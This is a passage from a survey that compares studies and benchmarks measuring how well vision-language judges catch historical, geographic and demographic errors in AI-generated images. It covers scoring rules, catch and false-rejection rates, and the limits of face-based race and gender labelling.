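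Whether FAGER accepts an image with one doubt or error depends on the length of the rubric. With *n* questions, one "unknown" lowers the score by 50/*n* points, so an image with no other deductions passes only if the rubric has at least 11 questions. One "no" lowers the score by 100/*n* points, so the image passes only if the rubric has at least 21. FAGER would therefore reject an accurate image with an unreadable inscription under an 8-question rubric, but accept a farmer with an anachronistic wristwatch under a 25-question one (24/25 is 96).

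Lim and colleagues describe the two thresholds as practical choices, kept the same for all their datasets, and suggest calibrating them in future. Calibration would help, but with any fixed threshold on an average, a picture that clearly fails a required item can still pass. A safer rule would reject such a picture however many other items it passes.

### Why "unknown" is needed, and why questions should stand alone

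Without an "unknown" option, the judge would have to guess whenever something was hidden, blurred or too small. A wrong "yes" lets an error through, and a wrong "no" triggers a needless edit. An "unknown" scores half a point, the same as the average for a coin toss, so the option doesn't change scores much compared with random guessing. It does separate doubts from errors, and the system could respond differently to each, for instance by zooming in on the tablet. FAGER loses much of this benefit when it averages the answers, because two "unknown" answers lower the score as much as one "no".

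Yang and colleagues score doubt differently. Their text-only model can reply that it can't answer from the caption, and this reply earns slightly more than a guess would on average. On a question with four options, it earns 0.30 points, compared with an average of 0.25 for guessing. They wanted to favour captions that leave something out over captions that mislead.

One doubt can also lower the score more than once when questions depend on one another. Suppose the judge can't determine whether the statue is holding a torch or a lamp, and three of the eight questions mention "the torch". If it answers "unknown" to all three, that doubt lowers the score by 18.75 points instead of 6.25. FAGER rewords its questions to prevent this, as in the earlier example of the apple.

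Rewording can also give points to a picture of the wrong object. If the prompt asks for an apple on a table and the picture shows an orange, "Is the main object on the table?" still earns a full point. This is acceptable only if failing the question about the apple's identity is enough to fail the whole picture, which might not be the case in a long rubric under FAGER's rule.

### Do the scores favour real pictures?

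The history figures given earlier, where FAGER beat FineGRAIN and VQAScore, come from Lim and colleagues' Factual A/B test, a larger experiment on five datasets. The table gives the share of pairs in which each method scored the real picture at least as high as the generated one.

| Dataset | Pairs | VQAScore | FineGRAIN | FAGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 99 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| History | 99 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
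| Amazon products | 50 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Culture | 30 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Objects requiring special knowledge | 100 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

FAGER scores highest on all five datasets. VQAScore is below one half on four of them, so on those four it usually rated the generated picture higher. That may be because generators are designed to match the words of the prompt, which is all VQAScore checks.

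One weakness of the design is that it counts ties as successes. Lim and colleagues reasonably defend this by noting that a generated picture may also be correct. But under this rule, a method that gave every picture the same score would get a perfect 1.00. With half credit for ties, it would get 0.50.

The test is also somewhat circular, because FAGER builds its rubrics partly from the datasets' reference pictures and is then tested on whether it prefers those datasets' real pictures. If the same photograph is used for both, its incidental details could end up in the rubric and give that photograph an advantage. The step that removes incidental details should limit this, but using a second photograph of the same subject would make the test cleaner.

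Most importantly for a repair loop, the test measures whether FAGER scores real pictures higher than generated ones, not whether it accepts the real ones. If every real picture scored 80 and every generated one 60, FAGER would get 1.00 on the test and still send all the real pictures for editing.

A small human study offers some outside support for FAGER's judgments. Five people with undergraduate degrees rated the factual correctness of ten pairs from the product dataset and ten from the culture dataset, but none from the history dataset. They could search for images when unsure. FAGER agreed with their preferences on 80 percent of the product pairs and 90 percent of the culture pairs, compared with 40 and 80 percent for FineGRAIN. With only ten pairs per dataset, FAGER's lead on culture is a single pair, and its 80 percent on products is compatible with a true rate from about 45 to 97 percent.

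### Answers that mix text and pictures

Chatbots increasingly answer with text and pictures together, so the judge has to check both and whether they match. In *FactVerse*, Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 requests for such answers in English and Chinese. One is for an introduction to the Brandenburg Gate with two pictures, one of the gate today and one of the gate as seen through the Berlin Wall in 1961.

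Their evaluation combines several of the designs above:

- FactJudge, a vision-language model (Qwen3-VL-8B) given extra training on 8,000 human-checked examples, explains any discrepancies and then gives a score.
- A separate model answers questions about the pictures. The questions and expected answers come from reference material that experts have verified.
- Fixed rules check whether the text mentions the key names and terms, and whether the answer has the requested number of pictures. CLIPScore adds a rough measure of whether text and pictures match.

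The results determine five scores, which cover the facts in the pictures, the facts in the text, the verified questions, the fit between text and pictures, and compliance with the request. The overall score is their unweighted average.

Shan and colleagues illustrate this with an answer about first aid for choking. The answer looks professional, but the picture shows the rescuer's hands on the breastbone instead of the abdomen, and the text refers readers to the picture for where to place their fists. An evaluation based on quality, coherence and helpfulness scores it 9.5 out of 10. FactVerse includes a check on whether the hands are on the abdomen, below the ribcage. The answer fails this check and scores 4.6 overall. It still scores 10 out of 10 for compliance, which raises the average. As with FAGER, a system deciding whether to show the answer would need a separate minimum score for factual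 accuracy.

Checking only the text would have missed most of the factual errors. GPT-5 with search and editing tools scored 86.5 out of 100 for facts in the text but 47.5 for facts in the pictures. GPT-4o paired with DALL-E 3 scored 81.1 for text and 27.2 for pictures. In one example, the text correctly says that a fiddler crab's claws differ in size, but the picture next to it shows a crab with equal claws.

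The full evaluation also agreed better with human experts than a single overall score did. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree (1 is perfect), was 0.61 when GPT-4o rated whole answers, 0.70 when GPT-4o replaced FactJudge in the full system, and 0.78 with FactJudge itself. So about half of the improvement came from the specially trained judge. The rest came from the surrounding checks, which had access to the verified facts, while GPT-4o apparently did not when rating whole answers. Removing the questions lowered tau from 0.78 to 0.67, and removing the rules lowered it to 0.72.

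## How well judges detect errors of period and place

A repair loop depends on its judge's catch rate, which is the share of faulty pictures it rejects, and its false rejection rate, which is the share of correct pictures it rejects. Few studies of historical errors report both. Many give a single accuracy or agreement figure, and these range from above 90 percent to not much better than chance. Much of that spread comes from differences in the kind of error. For example, a golf cart in a Berlin street in 1900 is far easier to catch than a map of Europe with borders from the wrong decade.

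### Modern objects in old photographs

AnachroBench, which appeared in November 2026, covers the easy end of that range. Park and colleagues collected 8,456 archive photographs from Germany, the United States, the Netherlands, France, Russia, Korea, China and Japan, all taken between 1870 and 1929. Gemini models removed pictures without clear signs of their era. For each remaining picture, a model picked whichever of 45 modern objects would look most natural in the scene, and an image editor added it in the style of the old photograph. The objects, which include golf carts, jeeps, helicopters and frisbees, all came into wide use after 1930. Two people checked each result for scale, placement and traces of editing, and both had to accept it. This left 1,600 pairs of original and altered photographs.

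The benchmark has three measures:

- *Inserted Object Perception* asks of both pictures, for example, "Is there a golf cart in the image?" The model must say no to the original and yes to the copy.
- *Era-Country Consistency* gives the model the country and period and asks whether the scene is consistent with them. Again, both answers must be right, so a model that always says yes scores zero.
- *Conditional Era-Country Consistency* takes only the altered pictures in which the model recognized the object, and counts how many of them it judged inconsistent with the setting.

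The conditional measure is the share of errors a judge catches among those it can see. But a judge might score well by rejecting anything that looks edited. To test for this, Park and colleagues made 572 more pictures in which the inserted object suited the period.

| Judge | Anachronisms rejected | Period-appropriate objects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.2% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1% | 96.1% |
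| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 99.6% |
| People | 88.9% | not tested |

Both columns count only pictures in which the judge recognized the inserted object. The human figure comes from three people who hadn't worked on the benchmark and judged 40 pairs per country. On a subset with the same balance of countries, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 95.2 percent, so it probably does this task better than they did. Of the 14 open models, only CogVLM2-19B (63.7 percent) and InternVL3.5-14B (62.6 percent) rejected more than half. Two versions of InstructBLIP, an older model, rejected none.

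Suppose that 20 of 100 generated pictures contain an anachronism like these and that the judge recognizes every object. At these rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash would reject about 18 of the 20 faulty pictures and 5 of the 80 good ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would reject about 16 faulty pictures and 13 good ones, so nearly half of the repairs it requested would be unnecessary. GPT-4o would reject almost none of the good pictures but would miss 5 of the 20 faulty ones.

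These estimates overstate the judges' accuracy, because judges in practice don't recognize every object. Averaged across the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered both object questions correctly about 63 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86 percent for GPT-4o. On the plain consistency question, with no adjustment for missed objects, Claude got about 56 percent of pairs right and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 82 percent.

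Gemini models chose the objects and painted them in, which may have helped Gemini as a judge. Park and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 repaint some of the pictures, and people accepted 432 of the new pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 95.8 percent of those anachronisms and GPT-4o rejected 82.3 percent, so the choice of editor doesn't explain Gemini's lead, although a Gemini model had still selected the objects.

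The type of object matters as much as the choice of judge. Averaged over all 18 models, judges rejected 62.9 percent of the fighter jets they recognized but only 10.3 percent of the frisbees. They recognized traffic cones in 92.8 percent of pairs but rejected only 20.1 percent of those they recognized. Presumably a jet suggests the modern world much more strongly than a cone does. Judges may treat a wristwatch on a medieval farmer more like a frisbee, since it is small and ordinary.

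Park and colleagues also deliberately left subtle anachronisms out of AnachroBench. For example, an object that reached Paris in 1890 but Seoul in 1925 would be an anachronism in a Seoul scene set between those years, but not in a Paris one. They didn't test errors of place separately, because every inserted object is wrong for its period.

### Seeing, knowing and applying

A judge can identify an object and date it correctly but still fail to connect the two. It may also detect the object when asked about it but overlook it when asked about the whole scene. AnachroBench's object question can't rule out this second failure, because it names the object. A model that answers yes to "Is there a frisbee?" might not have mentioned the frisbee without that prompt.

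Park and colleagues examined this using 84 hard pairs. In each, all six models had recognized the object and accepted the original photograph, but at least four had also accepted the altered copy. They then repeated the consistency question with a note containing the object's name and when it was invented or came into wide use.

GPT-4o rose from 10.7 to 92.9 percent of pairs correct, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 60.7 to 92.9 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 72.6 to 91.7 percent. Among the open models, InternVL3.5-14B rose only from 7.1 to 19.0 percent, Llama-3.2-11B stayed at 4.8 percent, and CogVLM2-19B fell from 4.8 to 1.2 percent. The low starting scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the pairs, but that can't account for GPT-4o's gain of 82 points.

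So GPT-4o could apply the relevant fact once it was given that fact. The experiment doesn't show whether it had lacked the date or overlooked the object, since the note supplied both. In another test on the same pairs, the models had to give their evidence and a reason. GPT-4o named the object in 23 of its 24 correct answers and in none of its 60 wrong ones. This suggests that it overlooked the object when it was wrong, although a model that believed traffic cones existed in 1900 might not mention them either.

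Llama-3.2-11B failed differently. It was the best of the 18 models at recognizing the objects, and it mentioned them in 20 of its 83 wrong answers. Sometimes it treated the object as compatible with the period, and sometimes it noted the inconsistency but still answered yes, so supplying facts doesn't help a judge that fails this way.

A rubric item gives a capable judge all the help that the note does, and more. "Is the street free of Métro entrances?" directs the judge to the right object without requiring it to know any dates. The judge then mainly has to see the object, which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did in roughly 85 percent of pairs. That figure roughly indicates the best these two models can do on inserted objects, assuming the rubric lists the right ones.

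The question's wording also affects weaker judges more. Park and colleagues tried two paraphrases of the consistency question on 160 pairs. Gemini's results changed by about one point at most and GPT-4o's by under five, but Llama-3.2-11B's dropped from 25.0 to 11.3 percent with one of the paraphrases. In all three versions "yes" meant that the scene was consistent, so the test doesn't measure how much a general tendency to say yes affects the results.

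### Listing likely anachronisms in advance

A model can predict many anachronisms from the prompt alone. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) based a check on this idea and tested it on HistVis, their dataset of 30,000 generated images. The prompts combine 100 everyday activities with ten periods, as in "A person listening to music in the 18th century". Three open generators (Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell) each generated ten images per prompt.

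In the first stage of the check, a language model reads the prompt, lists things that would be out of place, and writes a yes-or-no question about each. For the music prompt, one question might be "Is the person using audio devices, such as headphones or smartphones?" In the second stage, GPT-4o, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each answer the question from the picture, and the majority answer becomes the result.

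The approach suits these generators' mistakes because the objects they draw often seem to match the activity rather than the date. The pictures include headphones in the 18th century, a vacuum cleaner in the 19th and a laptop in the 1930s. When the language model proposed audio devices or ironing equipment as likely anachronisms, the judges almost always found them. Modern clothing was the most frequent anachronism, but the judges found it in a much smaller share of the cases where the language model had proposed it. The check flagged 20 percent of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the 19th century and 25 percent of its pictures of the 1930s.

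De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tested the verdicts by asking crowd workers about 1,800 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3. The three-judge vote agreed with the human majority 75 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for GPT-4o alone, 68 percent for Llama and 63 percent for Qwen. Voting helped a little, even though the other two judges were weaker than GPT-4o.

Whether 75 percent agreement is good depends on how many pictures contained an anachronism. If people flagged about as many pictures of the 19th century and the 1930s as the check did, a judge that approved every picture would have agreed with them 75 to 80 percent of the time. The share of anachronisms the judge caught would show whether it did better than that, but the study reports only overall agreement.

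The human answers are also a somewhat unreliable standard. Each picture was meant to have three raters, but only 2,040 of the 5,400 answers passed a filter for careless work. That is enough for three answers each on at most 680 pictures, so either the comparison covers well under half of the sample or some of its majorities consist of one or two people. The remaining raters agreed with one another fairly well (Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.63). But they were members of the public, who would notice a laptop in the 1930s but would mostly miss, in all probability, a coat cut in the style of 30 years later. The study therefore can't show whether the judges catch errors of that second kind.

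Such a list misses any error that isn't on it, and De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić acknowledge that theirs covers only prominent and recurring errors. AnachroBench's open question about the whole scene covers everything in principle, but a judge can still overlook the frisbee. A careful system could use both methods, first checking a targeted list and then prompting the judge to name every visible object and say when it came into use.

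### Subtler signs of time

Many errors of period don't involve an out-of-place object. A photorealistic picture of the Berlin Wall in 1983 has to show it standing, and a map of Europe in 1938 has to show that year's borders. *TempViz* (Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher, 2026) tests cues like these with 7,940 prompts about landscapes, animals, buildings, maps and artworks. Only part of the benchmark concerns history, because the landscape prompts test seasons and times of day and the animal prompts test ageing.

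Two trained annotators labelled a sample of 500 pictures from five open generators, recording whether each showed the right subject and the right time. Their agreement on time was very high (kappa 0.95). The researchers then had automatic judges assess the same pictures and scored their verdicts by macro F1. This score combines how often a judge's verdicts are right with how many of the real cases it finds, and averages the result over correct and incorrect pictures, so a judge can't do well by always giving the same verdict. Random guessing scored 47.7.

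GPT-5 was the best judge, scoring 72.0 with three worked examples in its instructions and 66.8 on the same simple question without them. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 65.8 and GPT-4o mini 62.0. These scores are clearly better than guessing, but a judge at this level would make frequent mistakes in a repair loop. CLIPScore had no significant correlation with the human labels. Comparing a caption with the prompt had a weak negative correlation for time (-0.18).

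Splitting the prompt into many questions did worse than asking one. The method followed TIFA, with Llama-3.3-70B writing at least seven questions per prompt and Qwen2.5-VL-32B answering them. Its score never exceeded 60. Questions that only break down the words of the prompt miss implied facts, so this result is not necessarily evidence against rubrics in general. For "a map of Europe in 1938", a useful question would have to name a border that was different in 1938.

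As a judge, GPT-5 made the most errors on animals and the fewest on maps, although people found that the generators did worst on maps. This is probably because so few maps were right, with accuracy as low as 15 percent, that a judge could do well by rejecting nearly all of them. Judging whether an alpaca looks one month old is harder because the image could easily be right or wrong.

Holtermann and colleagues left pictures of people out of TempViz to avoid mixing questions of time with questions of stereotype, so it doesn't cover clothing or hairstyles, which are among the main clues to the date of an ordinary scene. Its annotators weren't specialists in art or architecture, although they had reference pictures for those categories.

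### Artefacts that take expertise to date

In *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Ranjan, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can date objects from India. Their benchmark, TAB-VLM, has 600 multiple-choice questions about 1,600 artefacts, from prehistoric terracotta to modern works. The models saw only the pictures, without museum labels. The best of the ten models, GPT-5.2, answered 58.7 percent correctly, compared with 12.8 percent for random guessing. Its score varied widely between tasks.

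| Task | GPT-5.2 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Pick materials that were not available when the object was made | 92.1% | 6.25% |
| Name the object's period | 65.0% | 25% |
| Find the one object of four from a different period | 57.1% | 25% |
| Pick production techniques available at the time | 56.0% | 6.25% |
| Find three objects of five from the same period | 45.2% | 10% |
| Put four objects in chronological order | 37.2% | 4.2% |

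GPT-5.2 did best where the question supplied most of the evidence in words. A model trained on text about the history of plastics can rule out plastic for almost any ancient object, even if it can't identify the object's century. It did worst where it had to compare objects visually and put them in order. Scoring on that task is strict, since one swapped pair makes the whole order wrong, but 65 percent on naming a period from four options is also low.

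When models named the wrong period, they chose a neighbouring one 68 percent of the time. They also tended to treat worn objects as older. GPT-5.2 judged a weathered Classical sculpture to be older than a well-preserved Bronze Age seal, though the seal is at least 2,000 years older. A judge that relies on wear might therefore reject a new-looking seal in a generated Bronze Age scene, even though the seal should look new in that setting.

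TAB-VLM covers a single country. Its main results include no human score, so it is hard to say how well a non-specialist or a curator would do. It shows that newer models have improved only gradually on this kind of task. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 50.4 percent, about eight points below GPT-5.2.

An earlier study, *Bringing Rome to Life* (Ströbel, Guo and colleagues, 2024), compared models' judgments with those of 21 advanced history students. It used DALL-E 3 to generate 600 pictures of Roman triumphs, which were victory processions, and of the Lupercalia, a fertility festival. The prompts came from scholarly texts. The students were shown pairs of pictures made from the same prompt and chose the one that fitted the prompt better. GPT-4o made the same choice on 864 of 1,505 pairs, or 57.4 percent, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance.

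There is no way to know what a good score would have been, so this one may not be as poor as it sounds. Because of a wrong software setting, the students saw the pictures in sequence rather than at random, and too few of them judged the same pairs for Ströbel and colleagues to measure how often the students agreed with each other. Two students might well have disagreed too if both pictures were about equally good.

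The models also tended to rate single pictures higher than the students did on a scale of 1 to 5. For the triumphs, the students' average was 3.46, compared with 3.60 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 3.91 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.09 for GPT-4o. But Gemini rated the Lupercalia lower than the students did, at 3.03 against 3.31. If a judge adds the same amount to every rating, a developer can correct for it by raising the pass mark. That wouldn't have helped much here, because GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the students' no better than chance.

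These models are now old, but some leniency persists in later work. *ImagenWorld* (2026), a broad test of image generators, compared a model's ratings with human ones. The model's ratings of prompt relevance correlated well with people's (0.70), but it penalized visible flaws such as unreadable text too lightly. Those flaws weren't historical, but a judge that is lenient about unreadable text may also not check closely whether the text suits the period and place.

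GPT-4o did far better when it had specific questions to answer. In the user study for I-HallA, the benchmark based on textbook pictures, Lim, Choi and Shim had 53 people answer the same questions as GPT-4o, and its scores correlated with theirs at 0.95. But the study sampled only ten prompts, and it mixed factual pictures with faulty ones, which are much easier to tell apart than two attempts by one generator at the same Roman procession. GPT-4o probably did better than in the Roman study because of both the specific questions and the easier pictures.

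### Objects, places and people in famous photographs

Results from these studies are hard to compare because the judges, pictures and scores all differ. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) allows a cleaner comparison because it tests the same judges on several kinds of error. Its 36 judges also include newer models, among them Gemini-3.8-Flash, GPT-5.6 and the open model Kimi-K3, whereas AnachroBench's most recent commercial model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

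The researchers took famous images, mostly photographs but also paintings and film stills, and used GPT Image 2 to make 1,359 edits that each contradict one known fact. They added 148 edits that contradict no known fact, such as swapping one unnamed bystander for another, and 474 unedited originals. Two programs that look for traces of editing did little better than chance on these images, so a judge needed factual knowledge to detect the errors.

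In the basic version of the test, the judge says whether the image is real or fake and explains why. It gets full credit only if it answers "fake" and identifies either what changed or the fact that the change contradicts. The table gives the share of edits for which the judge got full credit.

| Error | Example | Gemini-3.8-Flash | GPT-5.6 | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A jet airliner in a campaign print from 1900 | 79.2% | 54.8% | 53.7% |
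| Detail of an event | Zidane in a blue shirt at the 2006 World Cup final, where France wore white | 66.2% | 20.7% | 31.0% |
| Place | Washington's Vietnam memorial at India's Salt March of 1930 | 58.4% | 19.1% | 22.5% |
| Visible text | "NAGOYA" instead of "NAGANO" on the 1998 Olympic emblem | 56.5% | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| Person | The novelist Karl May, who died in 1912, in *Casablanca* | 27.5% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

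Anachronistic objects are the easiest category for Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-5.6, as the older studies would suggest, but GPT-5.6 identified only about 55 percent of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 92 percent on AnachroBench, but there the judge is told the country and period and asked whether the scene fits, whereas the basic question here doesn't mention history.

The edits of place come closest to testing geographical errors, and GPT-5.6 and Kimi-K3 did not do well on them. However, there are only 89 of these edits, and some are also anachronisms. The Vietnam memorial opened in 1982, so a judge could reject it at the Salt March without knowing where either one belongs. Recognizing a country seems to be easier than recognizing a period. On AnachroBench's hard pairs, GPT-4o picked the right country from three options for 91.7 percent of the original photographs and the right period for 69.0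 percent. All six models were better at country than at period.

Asking directly about history helps. When the question told the judge to check the people, the event and the era against known facts, the results changed as follows:

| Judge | Catch rate, basic question | Catch rate, history question | False rejection rate, basic question | False rejection rate, history question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
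| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 66.3% | 80.5% | 5.3% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 40.9% | 61.0% | 4.2% | 8.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 45.5% | 61.7% | 4.4% | 7.8% |

These catch rates slightly understate the judges' performance because they include the 148 edits that contain no factual error. They also count rejections made for the wrong reason, which overstates how well the judges detect errors. With the history question, Gemini-3.8-Flash rejected 80.5 percent of the edits but correctly identified the problem in only 55.1 percent. For GPT-5.6, the figures were 61.0 and 36.0 percent. A language model graded the explanations, and it agreed with human graders 95 percent of the time on whether an answer deserved credit, so grading errors can't explain such a large gap. In a repair loop, a rejection for the wrong reason could lead the editor to change something that was already right and leave the error in place.

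Judging generated images is usually easier than this, because the judge has the prompt, which often gives the date and place, and may also have a rubric. Most generated images also show new scenes, while these images are so well known that a model's memory of the original can interfere with its judgment of the edited version.

When Bao and colleagues asked in writing whether a named person could have been present at an event, the three strongest models were right 80 to 84 percent of the time, so a lack of historical knowledge isn't the main reason for the low scores for people. To use that knowledge on a picture, a model first has to recognize the face, and even Gemini-3.8-Flash identified the intruder, or the person an edit had removed, in little more than a quarter of cases.

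## Checking the race and gender of the people depicted

Some historical prompts identify particular people, but many only name a group, such as "the crew of an American whaling ship in 1850". To check a picture of that crew, a system has to estimate both the race and gender of the people shown and the racial and gender makeup of such crews at the time. Either estimate can be wrong, and their errors combine.

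Suppose the historical estimate is right 93 percent of the time about whether a group was present, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time about whether that group appears in the picture. If the errors are independent, the verdict is right when both are right, or when both are wrong and the errors cancel out. That gives 0.93 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.05, or about 89 percent, so the system would be wrong about one time in nine for each group it checks.

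Mistakes about appearance also add up across a crowd. Researchers often label faces with FairFace, a classifier that assigns each face one of two genders and one of seven races (White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino). *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) cites FairFace's accuracy on race as 93.7 percent for White faces and 75.4 percent for the rest. If errors were independent, a picture of ten White people would have a 48 percent chance of at least one wrong race label, and a picture of ten people from the other groups would have a 94 percent chance. The real figures are probably lower, because faces in one picture share lighting and style, so errors tend to cluster. Still, one wrong label is enough to make the system count a group that isn't in the picture.

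### DoFaiR's measurement

Wan and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this kind with DoFaiR, a benchmark of 756 entries, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Each entry names a historical event and a role in it, and lists the groups that people in that role belonged to.

GPT-4o proposed the events and roles, covering the years since 1700 and six parts of the world. The system then searched Wikipedia for evidence, using queries that included a direct question for each group about whether any of its members took part. GPT-4o used the retrieved passages to label the dominant groups and all the groups involved, citing a passage for each label. Two student volunteers checked 130 entries and judged 92 percent of the dominant-race labels and 93 percent of the involved-race labels correct.

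To test a generator, the researchers ask it to show the faces of people in the role, and FairFace labels every face it finds. Four metrics compare the picture with the record. For example, an event may have had only White participants, while the picture shows mostly White faces with a few Black and East Asian ones.

| Metric | What it measures | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant-group accuracy | Share of the seven groups correctly shown as most common or not | 7/7 |
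| Involved-group accuracy | Share of the seven groups correctly shown as present or absent | 5/7 |
| Involved-group F1 | A weighted combination of two scores, one for groups that should be present and one for groups that should be absent | 0.5 and 0.8 before weighting |
| Diversity divergence | Groups shown minus groups really present, divided by seven | 2/7 |

Involved-group accuracy is 5/7 because the picture correctly includes White people and omits four other groups, but wrongly adds two. Diversity divergence is 2/7 because it shows three groups instead of one.

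Diversity divergence can mislead on its own. If every face in the picture were Black, the number of groups would be right and the divergence would be a perfect 0, even though every person's race was wrong. Involved-group accuracy would still be 5/7, the same as for the mostly White picture. Only dominant-group accuracy and F1 would be lower.

Wan and colleagues tested DALL-E 3 with a plain prompt and with two wordings of a diversity intervention, one of which asked for people "from diverse racial groups". They also tried three ways of limiting the damage to factual accuracy. The table gives the results for race, with the intervention results averaged over the two wordings.

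| Instructions to DALL-E 3 | Involved-group accuracy | Diversity divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| Diversity intervention | 56.5% | 29.7% |
| Intervention plus step-by-step reasoning | 63.9% | 22.3% |
| Intervention plus facts a language model recalled | 63.5% | 24.1% |
| Intervention plus facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 69.0% | 14.7% |

These percentages are averages over groups, so 64.9 percent means that the average picture was wrong about roughly 2.5 of the seven groups, not that about two thirds of the pictures were right. The interventions raised the number of errors to about 3.0, and the retrieved facts lowered it to about 2.2. Pictures with no people in them would average about 68 percent, because the average entry lists only 2.3 groups as involved.

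Some of the errors must come from FairFace rather than DALL-E 3. Even with the plain prompt, the pictures appeared to show an average of 1.3 groups too many, and misread faces would have that effect. FairFace also misreads non-White faces more often, so part of the fall under the interventions may be measurement error. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole fall, since the interventions are explicit instructions to make the kind of change that the metrics detected.

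The gender results are similar. One wording of the intervention lowered DALL-E 3's involved-group accuracy from 78.4 to 69.7 percent, and adding retrieved facts raised it to 79.3 percent. DALL-E 3's published results for the other wording are identical to Stable Diffusion's on all four metrics, which looks like a copying error. *FairImagen* (2025) found that two methods of balancing gender produced images with more women than the historical record supports when the prompts were about historically male subjects.

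The problem is smaller in generators that don't use such methods. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) found that most generators avoided inappropriate insertions and more often showed too little variety where it was appropriate. Methods that added variety often added too much on historical prompts, although rewriting prompts with attention to context gave a better balance. A demographic check is therefore most useful on generators that use methods to add variety. On other generators, there would be fewer real errors, so false rejections would make up a larger share of the images it flags.

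### Supplying the facts or checking the picture

Wan and colleagues add historical facts to the generator's instructions, a remedy they call Fact-Augmented Intervention. The source of the facts made a large difference. Recalled facts did no better on race than telling the model to think step by step, while facts retrieved from Wikipedia did better than the prompt with no intervention. However, the comparison favours retrieval, because they used the same kind of Wikipedia search to create the benchmark's labels. If Wikipedia omits a group, both the instruction and the label will probably omit it, and the benchmark will count the resulting picture as correct.

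This remedy has a big advantage over checking afterwards because it avoids the less reliable half of the comparison, labeling the race of a generated face. It also prevents some errors before the system generates an image.

A later check would still have plenty of errors to find, since the average picture was wrong about two of the seven groups, at least according to FairFace. A separate judge that sees the user's original prompt, without the intervention, also does not have to balance two instructions. In some of the step-by-step tests, the language model correctly concluded that only men had taken part, but then planned ways to change this because the diversity instruction still applied.

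Wan and colleagues didn't test a check of the finished image, so there is no direct comparison of the two approaches. Using both seems sensible, but the judge should get its facts from a different search where possible. Otherwise a group missing from the first search will also be missing from the rubric, and the judge will pass images that omit it.

### Estimating who was there

Wikipedia often lists who took part in a famous event, but there may be no passage to cite for "a person cooking in the 18th century". De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić therefore used a language model's estimates as the historical baseline for HistVis, their dataset of generated scenes from everyday life.

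For each activity and period, GPT-4o estimated a plausible percentage breakdown by gender and race. The researchers instructed it to consider social structures, legal constraints and customs worldwide, without concentrating on one region. They then used FairFace to label the gender and race of the people in the pictures, and calculated the difference between the estimated percentages and those in the pictures. If GPT-4o estimated that 70 percent of cooks were women, but 30 percent of the cooks in the pictures were, the pictures would under-represent women by 40 percentage points.

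By this measure, the generator FLUX.1 drew too many men, even for cooking and dining, where GPT-4o predicted mostly women until the 20th century. All three generators tended to over-represent White people in earlier periods, but non-White figures increased sharply in some categories, such as religion and agriculture. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić suggest that these patterns reflect associations in the training data more than the requested period.

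They compared the estimates with historical statistics from Our World in Data, a public collection of long-term data. They could do this for only three categories (education, agriculture and work) and only from the 19th century onwards. GPT-4o's average error was 4.64 percentage points, slightly lower than Llama-3.2-11B's 4.83. That is decent, but the average slightly overstates the model's accuracy because it counts the errors for men and women separately, though they are always equal. For the continents alone, GPT-4o's average error was about 5.6 points.

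The errors were also much larger for the oldest period tested, the 19th century, where GPT-4o was off by 17 points on Europe's share and 12.5 points on Asia's. The test didn't cover the 17th and 18th centuries, which make up a fifth of HistVis. It also didn't cover race, because the statistics don't include it and the researchers reasonably refused to convert countries into racial groups. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić warn that the estimates are not substitutes for historical records or expert annotation, and use them only to find large divergences.

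The estimates are even less suitable for judging a single picture. If a group made up 10 percent of the people in a job, about one in ten accurate portraits should show a member of that group. A worldwide average is also the wrong baseline for a prompt that names a place. An estimate for all sailors in 1850 would be little help in judging a picture of the crew of one American whaler.

### Labelling the faces

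Vision-language models can replace FairFace for judging the race and gender of people in a picture. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, tested nine small open models on about 2,000 real photographs from the dataset used to train and test FairFace, with equal numbers from each of the seven racial groups. InternVL2.5-8B, the most accurate model overall, labelled gender correctly about 97 percent of the time when some of the background was visible, but its accuracy on race varied greatly.

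| FairFace label | Face only | With some background |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 90.9% | 91.9% |
| Black | 92.6% | 90.1% |
| White | 82.0% | 79.9% |
| Indian | 52.5% | 70.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 45.1% | 57.8% |
| Latino | 50.0% | 53.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 19.4% | 41.6% |
| All seven | 61.8% | 69.3% |

When shown only the face, LLaVA-1.5-7B labelled 73 percent of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian, and LaViDa-Dream labelled 84 percent that way. A judge that makes this mistake could not reliably check the faces in a picture of Vietnamese and Chinese soldiers in their countries' 1979 war, and would do better to check the uniforms.

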